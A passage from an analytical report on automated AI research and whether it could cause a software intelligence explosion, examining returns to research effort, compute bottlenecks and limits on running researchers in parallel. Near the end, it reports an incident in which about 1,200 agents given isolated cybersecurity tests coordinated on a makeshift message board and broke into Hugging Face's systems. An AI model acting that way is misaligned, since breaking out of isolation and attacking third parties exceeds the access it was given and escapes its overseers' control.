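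Tadepalli makes fewer adjustments, because he counts new abilities separately and limits r to the efficiency of running models. He draws 200,000 pairs of values, with efficiency growth mostly between 0.42 and 2.02 log points a year and staff growth between 0.64 and 1.15. Of the resulting values of r, 56% are above 1, and the middle 95% run from 0.45 to 2.52. His weighted average for efficiency growth includes one very low figure, 0.09 log points a year, which counts only the gains that don't depend on the scale of training. Without it, and with the other weights kept in the same proportions, the average would be about 1.08 and r would be about 1.26.

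| Estimate | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, vision | Training efficiency | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill, language | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Training efficiency | Staff and compute | 0.96 | none given |
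| Eth and Davidson | All software improvements | Mixed | none given | 1 to 4 (best guess) |
| Forethought | All software improvements | Authors, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (assumed) |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | Company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

These estimates are not independent. The first four use estimates of training efficiency from Epoch AI or people who worked there. Forethought's estimate starts from the first row, and Eth and Davidson also rely heavily on that row. Together, the estimates therefore support an r of around 1 or a little higher less strongly than seven independent results would.

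### Which way the errors point

An estimate of r that counts only papers on language leaves out researchers in other fields whose ideas language models use. For example, residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, came from computer vision. Similarly, counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out the people at universities and other companies whose work they build on. As with Stockfish's borrowing from shogi programs, the true r is higher than the estimate if the uncounted researchers grew in number more slowly than the counted ones.

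Estimates based on company staff probably overstate the growth of useful research effort, and so understate r. Suppose the leading companies, growing 0.86 log points a year, contribute half of the useful effort, and the wider sector, growing 0.21, contributes the other half. Total effort then grows by about 0.53 log points a year, and r is 1.7 instead of 1.07. The correction would be smaller if ideas from outside the leading companies often fail at the scale on which those companies train their models.

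Estimates of r based on papers could be too high or too low. The leading companies publish little of their research, and their staff has grown very quickly, so paper counts may understate the growth in effort and make r look too high. Larger teams have a similar effect on Ho and Whitfill's count, since a paper with six authors counts the same as one with two.

**Constant progress.** A simple ratio of growth rates gave an r for Stockfish that was almost three times too high, because the engine was not on its steady path. AI software could have the same problem, but it should settle more quickly than most fields because its workforce is growing fast. In the idea production function, any gap between the actual and steady growth rates closes at a rate of lambda times the growth of effort. With lambda at 1 and staff growing at a rate of 0.86 a year, half of a small gap closes in about ten months.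 With Stockfish's lambda of 0.39, it takes about two years, so the data could still include part of the early surge.

The estimate of r could also be too low. Ho and Whitfill assume that efficiency has improved at a constant rate, but the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 may have sped up progress. If so, averages over a longer period understate recent progress.

The estimates based on authors and papers use training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends on inference efficiency. Eth and Davidson work out how much the two could differ. For a given training budget, developers get the best results by increasing a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. An improvement that achieves the same performance with a model half the size therefore also halves the data it needs. Running the model then takes half as much compute, while training it takes a quarter as much.

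If all progress were of this kind, inference efficiency would grow half as fast as training efficiency, and r would be half as large. The estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95, and the one for vision from 1.26 to 0.63. Other improvements, such as storing a model's numbers with fewer digits, mainly make the model more efficient to run. In OpenAI's data on image classifiers, inference efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16, which suggests that these effects roughly balanced out. The data cover only one type of model in the 2010s, though, and language models could differ.

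Tadepalli avoids the problem for half of his average by using the price of running models, although growing training compute probably inflates that half.

Estimates of training efficiency usually leave out gains made after the main training run, while the count of papers includes papers by the people who work on those gains, so r comes out too low. The size of the correction is uncertain. Eth and Davidson's evidence would justify a factor of up to 2, but Davidson and Houlden use 1.45 because these techniques may run into diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. Some of the gains, such as those from reasoning models, need more compute for each answer, so they don't increase the number of AI researchers that the chips can run.

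The correction doesn't apply to Tadepalli's main figure, which compares the prices of finished models that reach the same score and so already includes the effects of whatever their developers did after the main training run.

AI companies report that their researchers already work faster with AI tools. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research effort in the years he covers. If AI supplied a larger share, research effort grew faster than staff did, and r is lower than 1.07.

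### Can the data tell an r of 0.7 from an r of 1.5?

The estimates of AI software progress can't distinguish an r of 0.7 from an r of 1.5. If company staff grows 0.86 log points a year, an r of 0.7 implies that AI software becomes 1.8 times as efficient each year, and an r of 1.5 implies 3.6 times. The estimate with the most weight in Tadepalli's average, from Gundlach and colleagues, is 3.2 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 that includes both rates.

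Tadepalli's full interval for r is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.44 on a logarithmic scale. An r of 0.7 is about one standard deviation below his central estimate, and 1.5 is about 0.8 above it. Excluding both values with 95% confidence would require a standard deviation of about 0.19, even if the central estimate fell halfway between them. That would take a much better measure of how fast models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

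Even with a better measure of efficiency, r would depend on how research effort is counted. If efficiency grows by exactly 0.92 log points a year, r is 0.80 when research effort includes compute and 4.4 when it includes only staff across the sector. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since the compute-weighted measure covers what the leading companies put into their research and the sector measure covers the wider group of people whose ideas those companies can use.

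The data are more useful for testing values of r far from 1. If AI software had the same returns as the US economy, about 0.3, staff growth of 0.86 log points a year would produce efficiency gains of only about 0.26 log points a year, or 30%. That is below the 90% interval of Gundlach and colleagues' inference estimate and the 95% interval for training on text. Of the four figures in Tadepalli's average, only the 0.09 a year for gains that don't depend on the scale of training is low enough to fit an r of 0.3.

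## Do algorithm gains depend on growing compute?

Every estimate of r for AI software comes from years in which compute was growing quickly. The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold each year, and the leading companies' spending on research compute grew almost as fast. If AI systems took over the research on a fixed stock of chips, that growth would stop. Progress could then slow because some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, and because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Retraining experiments suggest that larger runs account for a good part of the measured gains. The most common correction for compute as a research input puts nearly every estimate of r below 1, but the evidence conflicts on how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips.

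### Retraining models with old algorithms

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and six co-authors looked for the source of past gains. They replaced the components of a small transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components cut compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM network, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

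The researchers did not test three other improvements. Published estimates of their gains are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word, 3-fold for better training data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the tested improvements, these bring the total gain to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same years in their 2024 study of language models.

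To see whether size explained the gap, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. In both, the error above an irreducible floor falls as a power of compute, but at different speeds:

transformer: error above the floor = constant × compute^(−0.093)

LSTM: error above the floor = constant × compute^(−0.067)

If an LSTM gets ten times its previous compute, a transformer needs only about 5.3 times its own previous compute (10^(0.067/0.093)) to improve by the same amount. The transformer's advantage almost doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. A transformer with four of its components replaced by older versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those components save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

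Extending these lines to the training budgets of 2023 gives much larger savings:

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Balancing model size against training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at any size | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes whose value depends on size make up 88% of the total. The remaining gap to the 22,000-fold estimate is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, tokenizers or many small inventions that the experiments left out.

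The total is an extrapolation to the training runs of 2023, which used roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in the experiment. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860-fold. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs.

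Ho and colleagues had concluded from the scores of published models that better algorithms have a negligible effect on the exponents. But published models differ in many ways at once, which makes a change in exponent hard to detect. The retraining experiments compared the two designs on the same data, so they are better evidence that the exponents differ, though weaker evidence of how much the difference mattered in 2023.

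### What a fixed stock of chips would leave

The 88% is not the share of progress that would disappear if compute stopped growing. With compute fixed at 2023's level, a developer would have got the transformer's full 352-fold saving as soon as someone invented it, but the saving would not have grown after that. At 2017's compute levels, the saving was about 77-fold, so larger runs multiplied it by four or five over the next six years. That added about 0.25 log points a year to measured progress without any new invention.

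The rate of progress at fixed compute therefore depends on the level at which compute is fixed. At 10^16 calculations per training run, which is tiny by current standards, algorithms improved about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 0.27 log points a year. At the amount of compute used in 2023, the same inventions gave a 3,360-fold improvement, or 0.74 log points a year. If research effort grew by 0.86 log points a year, as staff numbers at the leading companies have since late 2022, r would be between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the level of compute. This is only an illustration, because the staff figures cover later years.

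Counting only the changes that help equally at any size gives a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, or 0.09 log points a year. Tadepalli's average includes this very low figure, which on its own would put r at about 0.1. It understates the gains possible with a fixed stock of chips because it excludes those from the transformer.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models but invent nothing new. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs grow, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. Studies that use an old baseline can therefore report rapid gains that today's developers could not get by changing their algorithms.

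Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that the usual model is wrong. It multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute, so either can substitute for the other without limit. They describe an extreme alternative:

capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

With compute fixed at 100, raising the quality of algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. Under these assumptions, an AI system that quickly invented much better algorithms could not raise capability above 10,000 without more hardware.

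But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that algorithms may work best in large runs because researchers expected runs to be large. While compute budgets were growing several-fold a year, researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed budget. They might look for such methods if they faced a permanent limit, as academic laboratories, which have far fewer chips, already do to some extent. No one has tested how much progress this search would yield.

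Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r already accounts for part of this effect with a factor of 9/16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such algorithms as weak evidence against projecting past progress into the future. It also says they could be part of a plausible argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

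### Counting compute as part of research

Compute also limits how many ideas researchers can test. Ho and Whitfill correct r for this with a production function in which research effort depends on both inputs:

research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

The exponents come from companies' research budgets. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input until an extra dollar would add the same amount of progress whichever input it went to. Each input's share of the budget then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute, so its exponent would be about two thirds. If companies misjudge the value of their inputs, the shares reflect their beliefs rather than the true elasticities.

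Now let AI systems supply all the labour on a fixed stock of chips. Labour grows in proportion to A, the efficiency of the software, while compute stays put, so research effort grows only as A^(1/3). The feedback loop becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(lambda/3 − beta)

Growth speeds up only if lambda / 3 is greater than beta, which means that r has to exceed 3 instead of 1, or equivalently that r / 3 has to exceed 1. Dividing by three lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, based on papers, from 1.89 to 0.63, the one for vision from 1.26 to 0.42, and the one based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 0.96 to 0.32. Even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, just above 1.

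Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller correction for the same problem, multiplying r by about 0.75. In their adjusted estimates, this lowers r from 4 to 3. A factor of one third would lower it to 1.3, and the later steps in their calculation would then take it well below 1.

The correction assumes that labour's share stays at one third however many AI researchers there are. A constant share implies a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. If the elasticity is higher, plentiful AI labour can more easily replace scarce compute, so labour's share rises towards one and the correction gradually disappears. If it is lower, compute becomes the bottleneck and labour's share falls towards zero.

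### The ceiling when compute is hard to replace

An elasticity below 1 puts a limit on how much extra labour can achieve. The general formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, is:

research effort = (½ × compute^rho + ½ × labour^rho)^(1/rho)

Here rho is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 / (1 − rho). A rho of −0.4 gives an elasticity of about 0.71. Set compute, labour and effort to 1 today, then hold compute at 1 and let labour grow. Because rho is negative, labour^rho shrinks towards zero, and effort approaches:

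ceiling = ½^(1/rho) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

Even with a million times as many researchers, the field would have less than six times today's research effort. The table compares this result with those for two higher elasticities. The figures don't account for duplicated work among researchers working at the same time.

| Growth in labour, with fixed compute | Effort, elasticity 0.71 | Effort, elasticity 1 | Effort, elasticity 2.58 |
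|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 32 | 330 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 1,000 | about 320,000 |

The ceiling also depends on how much weight compute has. It falls to 2.8 times today's effort if compute has two thirds of the weight, and rises to about 16 times if labour does. If the elasticity is only a little below 1, the ceiling is too high to matter for a long time. At an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights, it is about 270 times today's effort.

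Ideas would keep getting harder to find even after research effort reached its ceiling. Suppose AI labour immediately raised research effort to 5.7 times today's level and held it there. With the beta of 0.93 estimated for AI software, each doubling of efficiency would cut the speed of progress by almost half, returning it to today's pace after fewer than three doublings. With research effort fixed, growth could accelerate indefinitely only if beta were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. A constant team of human researchers would then also produce accelerating progress, which no field in this record has shown over the long run.

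### What laboratory budgets show

The main estimate of the elasticity in this debate comes from manufacturing plants, and AI research probably doesn't resemble manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it in AI companies, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method uses prices to infer how easily companies can replace researchers with compute. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily make the switch will buy much more compute per researcher, while one that can't will change little. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in compute per researcher for each 1% change in wages relative to the price of compute. Over the decade, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies greatly increased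 their compute per researcher. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 that allows for uncertainty in the data. At that value, halving the price of compute would lead a company to use about six times as much per researcher.

This calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful for research in every year. But the experiments researchers need may grow with the models they are trying to improve. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models:

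frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x adjusts for smaller tests. If researchers can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth as large, x is 1,000. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on experiments, as we would expect if their researchers could not do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. The true value can't be negative, but zero is well within the margin of error. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

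Both results hold in most of the checks. Leaving out 2024, when AI tools may have started to contribute, hardly changes them. Using data from 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, just under the threshold of 1. The second estimate stays near or below zero in these checks.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of the analysis. The technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of their second equation, so the close statistical fit is largely automatic. In effect, the equation measures whether companies' headcount varied with relative prices after accounting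 for the size of their training runs, and headcount barely did.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates instead that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two estimates differ partly because Epoch AI counts any training that did not directly produce a public model as an experiment. The size of the ratio between experiment and final training compute does not affect the elasticities, but a change in that ratio over the decade would.

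In their paper, Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. They note that the first has better data, but that if it were right, adding training compute to it should not have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow.

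### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Tom Davidson summarised the compute objection in his essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* One answer is that experiments need not be large. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that more research could improve these predictions. The retraining study's final experiments, for example, took three days on eight graphics processors that were already several years old. Training each design at several sizes showed that the transformer's advantage grows with size, a trend that a comparison at one size would miss.

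But the same study shows that the predictions can be unreliable, because a modest error in the exponent makes the highest estimate of the gain 70 times the lowest. Researchers made a similar mistake when balancing model size against training text. An influential 2020 study recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, partly because it had measured the trend on models that were too small. Following this advice at 2023's scale would have taken about 3.7 times as much compute as necessary. A small test could also lead researchers to drop an algorithm that performs poorly at that size but would outperform the alternatives at a larger one.

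Prediction would also have to keep improving. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a larger x means more useful experiments from the same chips, but a constant x has no effect on whether growth accelerates. Extra AI researchers would escape the bottleneck only if they kept finding ways to learn more from each calculation. They might do this by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ideas to test, or stopping failed runs sooner.

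Better algorithms could also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a software improvement halves the compute needed both to run an AI researcher and to carry out an experiment, the same chips support twice as many of each. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort regardless of the elasticity, because neither becomes scarce relative to the other. The threshold for the feedback loop is then r = 1 again, and neither the division by three nor the ceiling applies.

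This argument requires inference and training efficiency to improve together. Running an AI researcher is mostly inference, while many experiments are training runs. If inference gets cheaper much faster than experiments do, experiments become the bottleneck, and the ceiling returns if the elasticity is below 1.

The size of the experiments also matters. If developers use each efficiency gain to train a more capable model on the same chips, the number of frontier experiments that fit on those chips stays the same, because better software helps training runs and experiments equally. Developers could instead keep capability fixed and train models with less compute, which would free up chips for more experiments and a larger AI workforce, at least until the simplest savings ran out. A feedback loop in the efficiency of AI software may therefore be easier to sustain than one in the capability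 of the models.

### Hardware and software growing together

Hardware and software gains have been broadly similar in many fields, including chess, factoring, SAT solving and mathematical optimisation. This would be a coincidence if algorithms could improve without more compute.

There are several possible explanations for why hardware and software improved together. Faster machines let researchers try more ideas, which fits the worry about experiments. They also let people tackle larger problems, where a better algorithm saves more, as Sherry and Thompson's survey showed for algorithms in general and the retraining experiments showed for the transformer. Or both may have improved because the computer industry was hiring more people to work on each.

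Algorithms often improve at a different rate from hardware. Compilers improved far more slowly than hardware, and the main algorithms for linear programming stalled after 2004 although computers kept getting faster, so faster hardware is not enough to produce better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers a decade of language models, in which algorithms gained about 20-fold at the smallest scales, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years, and far more at the largest scales. Hardware kept improving in all of these cases, so none of them shows what happens to algorithms when it stops improving.

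## How many researchers can usefully work at once?

Even with enough compute for every experiment, extra researchers speed up a field only if they can usefully work on different things at the same time. Lambda, the exponent on research effort, measures how much extra researchers add. Published values run from about 0.2 to 1.4. With 100 times as many researchers, progress would be 2.5 times as fast at the low end and more than 600 times as fast at the high end. The standard equation also allows progress of any speed, given enough researchers, which can't be right. A 2026 model by the economist Phil Trammell adds a ceiling on that speed, but nobody knows how high it is for AI research.

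### From thousands of researchers to millions

The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold, and Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. AI systems could multiply much faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers what happens once they match human researchers. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, it would take a little over a year to run 18 times as many AI systems at the same cost. This estimate is slightly optimistic because part of that growth comes from spending more on hardware.

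The first jump could be larger still. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that AI models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours:

10 trillion / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

If the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so full automation could increase their research workforce about a thousandfold or more. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

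When effort grows slowly and steadily, lambda hardly matters for a forecast, because the technology's growth rate is r times the growth rate of effort. But if the workforce grows 1,000-fold overnight, progress immediately becomes 1,000^lambda times as fast, and beta matters only later, as the technology improves.

When AI systems do the research and their improvements add to the workforce, r determines whether progress accelerates, and for a given r, lambda determines how sharply. Chan and colleagues average estimates for three areas of machine learning and get a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by 31%, and growth becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings. With the same r but a lambda of 0.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by only 4%, and a tenfold increase takes about 60 doublings.

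### What economists know about lambda

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines economists' many estimates of lambda in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of which features of a study raise or lower its estimate. The average estimate is about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 15%.

Estimates tend to be higher when a study measures research by labour and lower when it covers only rich countries. They are also higher when a study uses instrumental variables, a technique that can correct for errors in the input data. Such errors usually pull an ordinary estimate towards zero, so the true average may be above 0.2. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias.

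In principle, an estimate of lambda transfers between fields more easily than an estimate of r, because lambda doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the technology. But the literature behind the 0.2 figure mostly covers patents and productivity in countries, regions and firms. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked these models only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an automated workforce might produce.

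Estimates of lambda from areas closer to AI differ widely. Lambda was about 0.39 for the chess engine Stockfish, although its developers can run thousands of tests independently. The average of 1.40 for machine learning would mean that researchers make one another more productive, the opposite of stepping on toes. That average is probably a statistical accident, because each estimate behind it rests on an average growth rate, which reveals little about lambda on its own. Forethought uses 0.6 in its model of a software intelligence explosion, but says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence for the value.

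### A hundred times as many researchers

Suppose a technology improves by 1 log point a year, close to the recent rate for AI software, and r is 1, so beta equals lambda. The field then expands its research workforce 100-fold and keeps it at that size.

| | Lambda = 1 | Lambda = 0.5 | Lambda = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up from 100 times as many researchers | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Immediate speed-up from 1,000 times as many | 1,000 | 32 | 4 |
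| Years for the original team to make the technology 100 times better | 99 | 18 | 7.6 |
| Years for the hundredfold team to do the same | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The larger team always finishes sooner, but by less than five years when lambda is 0.2. The original team does better at a low lambda because beta is also low, so progress slows less as the technology improves.

In all three cases, the larger team is back to the original pace of 1 log point a year once the technology is 100 times better. By then, fishing out has cancelled the whole speed-up, since 100^lambda × 100^(−beta) equals 1 when lambda and beta are equal. Lambda changes how soon the field reaches that point, and r determines how much the technology improves before the speed-up is gone.

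### An equation without a speed limit

Work that includes a one-hour experiment can't be finished in ten minutes, no matter how many researchers there are, but the idea production function doesn't include this limit. For any lambda above zero, it implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers doubles the quality of its software in a year. Doing it in ten minutes would mean working 52,560 times as fast. According to the function, that would take about 53 million researchers if lambda is 1, which is within the range that Chan and colleagues think one developer could run, and only 2.4 million if lambda is 1.40.

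A low lambda makes the problem harder to see but doesn't remove it. At 0.2, the ten-minute doubling takes 4 × 10^23 times as many researchers, an absurdly large but finite number. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation implies infinite progress from infinite labour, and that real constraints rule this out.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from ordinary production. A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. A research field that doubles its inputs may not double its output. Ideas are nonrival, so if two teams produce the same blueprint, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if the field can split its work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the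 results.

His example is a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

### A ceiling that technology can raise

Trammell's essay summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), which adds another input to the standard model. He calls it parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. For the robot factory, this could be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. Whichever input is scarcer limits research effort:

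effective research effort = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

With today's tools, adding researchers helps only up to a ceiling. Better tools raise the ceiling, so the model implies no permanent limit on the speed of research. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that research was limited more by a shortage of inputs than by the ceiling. If he is right, we can learn little about the ceiling from historical data, because fields seldom reached it.

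A simplified version shows how this changes the threshold of r = 1. Suppose that each time software quality doubles, the ceiling rises by s doublings. In the feedback loop, the number of AI researchers doubles too. If s is less than 1, there are eventually more researchers than the ceiling allows, and from then on:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(s × lambda − beta)

Progress now accelerates only if s × r is greater than 1. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which in this version depend on s:

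- If s is at least 1, the ceiling keeps up with the researchers and the usual threshold applies.
- If s is between 1/r and 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If s equals 1/r, growth settles at a constant rate, which may be higher than before automation.

Growth slows down if s is below 1/r. For growth to accelerate, s has to exceed 0.72 if r is 1.39, or 0.93 if r is 1.07, the figure based on company staff. At the lower r, even a small lag in coordination tools would prevent acceleration. In this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 is no longer enough for one.

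Trammell argues for the ceiling but does not measure it. One argument is that no number of chips could try every possible model. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. This shows that some limit exists, but not whether AI research would reach it with a thousand researchers or a trillion.

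### Steps that have to happen in order

Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening a single experiment takes something else, such as faster chips. The longest wait is probably for training runs, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each generation of models had to finish training before researchers could start the next, there would be at most four generations a year, however many researchers there were.

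Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to teams of people and AI systems. If a share q of the work must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, a team n times as large works faster by:

speed-up = 1 / (q + (1 − q) / n)

When q is 10%, doubling the team makes the work 1.8 times as fast. A team 100 times as large is 9.2 times as fast, one 1,000 times as large is 9.9 times as fast, and no team can be 10 times as fast. Lambda estimated from the first doubling would be 0.86, but estimated from growth between 100 and 200 times the original size, it would be 0.06. An estimate from a slowly growing field can therefore be accurate for that field but badly wrong for a thousandfold increase in team size.

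Amdahl's law assumes the project stays the same size. Under Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites as a counterpoint, a larger team can take on a larger problem in the same time. AI researchers could use the three months of a training run to explore many more designs for the next model. Each generation might then improve more, although the number of generations per year would not change.

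Developers can also avoid some of the waiting. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or using more efficient training to reach a given level of capability sooner, but they don't know how far either approach can go. One version of Forethought's model assumes that training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Part of each gain then goes into shorter training runs, so if the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software quality, it doubles after six instead.

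In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) considers what would happen if each round of improvement took some minimum time. Growth would accelerate until the rounds reached that minimum and then continue at a constant, very fast rate. If every round doubled software quality and none could take less than a month, the growth rate would stop rising at 4,096-fold a year. Some rounds can be very short, because an agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, without any retraining. But Ord thinks that repeating this without changing the model is very unlikely to lead to runaway growth.

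AI researchers may also think faster than people, which would speed up sequential steps that extra copies can't. Forethought imagines replacing each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. With lambda at 0.5, 900 researchers working at human speed would progress 30 times as fast as one. Thirty researchers working 30 times as fast would progress about 164 times as fast (30 × √30) if experiments sped up as well. On the same chips, each experiment would take as long as before, so the speedup would be smaller.

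### Duplicated ideas and the cost of combining them

Suppose 100 researchers each choose at random among 100 equally promising ideas. On average they try 63 different ideas, and 37 researchers repeat somebody else's work. A thousand researchers would try almost all 100, so ten times as many researchers would test only 1.6 times as many ideas.

*Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that AI research could duplicate effort because many groups are setting up automated loops to optimise the same type of program. It recommends that researchers work out which tools will appear anyway and spend their own effort on harder, longer-term problems. The loops may use different strategies and prompts, so combining their results could still be worthwhile.

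Research results often yield less in combination than the sum of their separate gains. In the retraining experiments on language models, about a third of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, disappeared when the improvements were combined, because their effects partly overlapped. When teams find such improvements in parallel, their separate results will overstate how much they improve the finished model.

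*The Novelty Bottleneck* also starts from Brooks's law, under which the communication a team needs grows with the square of its size. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. Organisations avoid most of this communication by dividing people into groups, but then a discovery in one group may reach another late or not at all.

### Many copies of one model

The estimates of lambda come from data on human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into a single measure of effort, which lets them use data on people to predict what AI systems would do. As they state, this assumes that all these inputs interact with the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. Lambda could be higher or lower for copies of one AI model than for people.

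Copies of an AI model may duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do. Trammell notes that copies share the same biases, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. Suppose that 100 copies all prefer the same 20 of 100 promising ideas and choose among those 20 at random. They would try about 20 ideas, a third as many as 100 people choosing at random from all 100 would try. Trammell expects developers to reduce this problem eventually by training copies to think differently, since neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

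Copies should also be easier to coordinate, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs directly. If each copy could see what the others were testing, 100 copies could cover all 100 ideas. Forethought speculates that large teams could be 3 to 10 times as capable if copies exchanged their internal activations instead of using language. Trammell expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can work together usefully. After that, progress could again depend on how quickly the ceiling rises.

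AI agents have already coordinated in large numbers without being asked to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation, but the agents organised themselves on a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident doesn't show how much faster 1,200 agents would solve a research problem than 120 would.

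### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can run in parallel. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and recording when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way. The problem could be how to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the largest useful group size grows. The experiment would also have to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from fishing out, since a larger group uses up the easy improvements sooner.

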